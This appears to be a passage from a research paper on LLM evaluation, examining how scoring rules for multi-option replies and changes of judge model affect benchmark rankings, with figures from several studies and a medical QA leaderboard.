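Some studies found little or no change in rank. In Hasan and Lwowski's audit of image benchmarks, two-letter responses were very rare and changing the fallback didn't robustly reorder the models.

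Most scoring rules give the same result when models reply with one letter. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested 13 models on legal multiple-choice questions with a prompt that allowed one letter only. For nine of them, fewer than 0.5% of responses were unreadable. The study's main estimates measure how well models pick the right option without seeing the question. They normally exclude unreadable responses, and marking those responses wrong instead changed none of the estimates by more than 0.001. The original parser and a corrected one also agreed on all 32,512 responses compared from two models. This is good evidence that a short, clear request can make the choice of rule almost irrelevant, but it is weaker evidence about small models that don't follow the request.

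Changing the judge can also leave the ranking almost unchanged. Berriche and colleagues had a second judge regrade responses from nine models, three of them with 8 billion parameters. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.98. However, under the grading prompt, the judge had to take the most prominent or final answer if a response gave several inconsistent ones. The comparison therefore tests whether two capable models apply the same rule alike, but not what would happen if one of them rejected such responses.

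Those grading records also suggest that responses with no identifiable answer were rare. The main judge extracted an answer in 99.98% of multiple-choice gradings and 97.87% of open-ended ones. Berriche and colleagues attribute the lower open-ended rate to models that mention several possible names or codes without choosing one. The records don't count every unresolved response, since a judge told to take the most prominent answer may extract one from "B or C". Even so, they suggest that an unclear rule would harm the reliability of free-text leaderboards more than that of multiple-choice ones.

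Even when few responses name several options, the scoring rule can change the order of models with nearly equal scores. On the 35,893 single-answer questions in *TCMQA*, 12 of the 28 neighboring pairs in the ranking of 29 models are less than one point apart. Under an any-match rule, the lower-scoring model in any of these 12 pairs would move ahead if it named the right option among others in one more response per hundred than its neighbor did. The standard error of each score is at most 0.26 points, so several of these leads are too large to dismiss as sampling error from the choice of questions.

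The broad order on that leaderboard is much less likely to change with the scoring rule. Qwen2-1.5B leads Gemma-3-12B by 22.7 points on the same questions. To close that gap under an any-match rule, Gemma-3-12B would need to have named the right option among others on at least 22.7% of them, which seems unlikely in replies of 16 tokens or fewer. The rule is therefore more likely to affect a choice between two models with adjacent scores than a choice between one at the top of the table and one in the middle. Counting the replies with two letters in the released outputs would show whether any of the 12 close pairs could change places.
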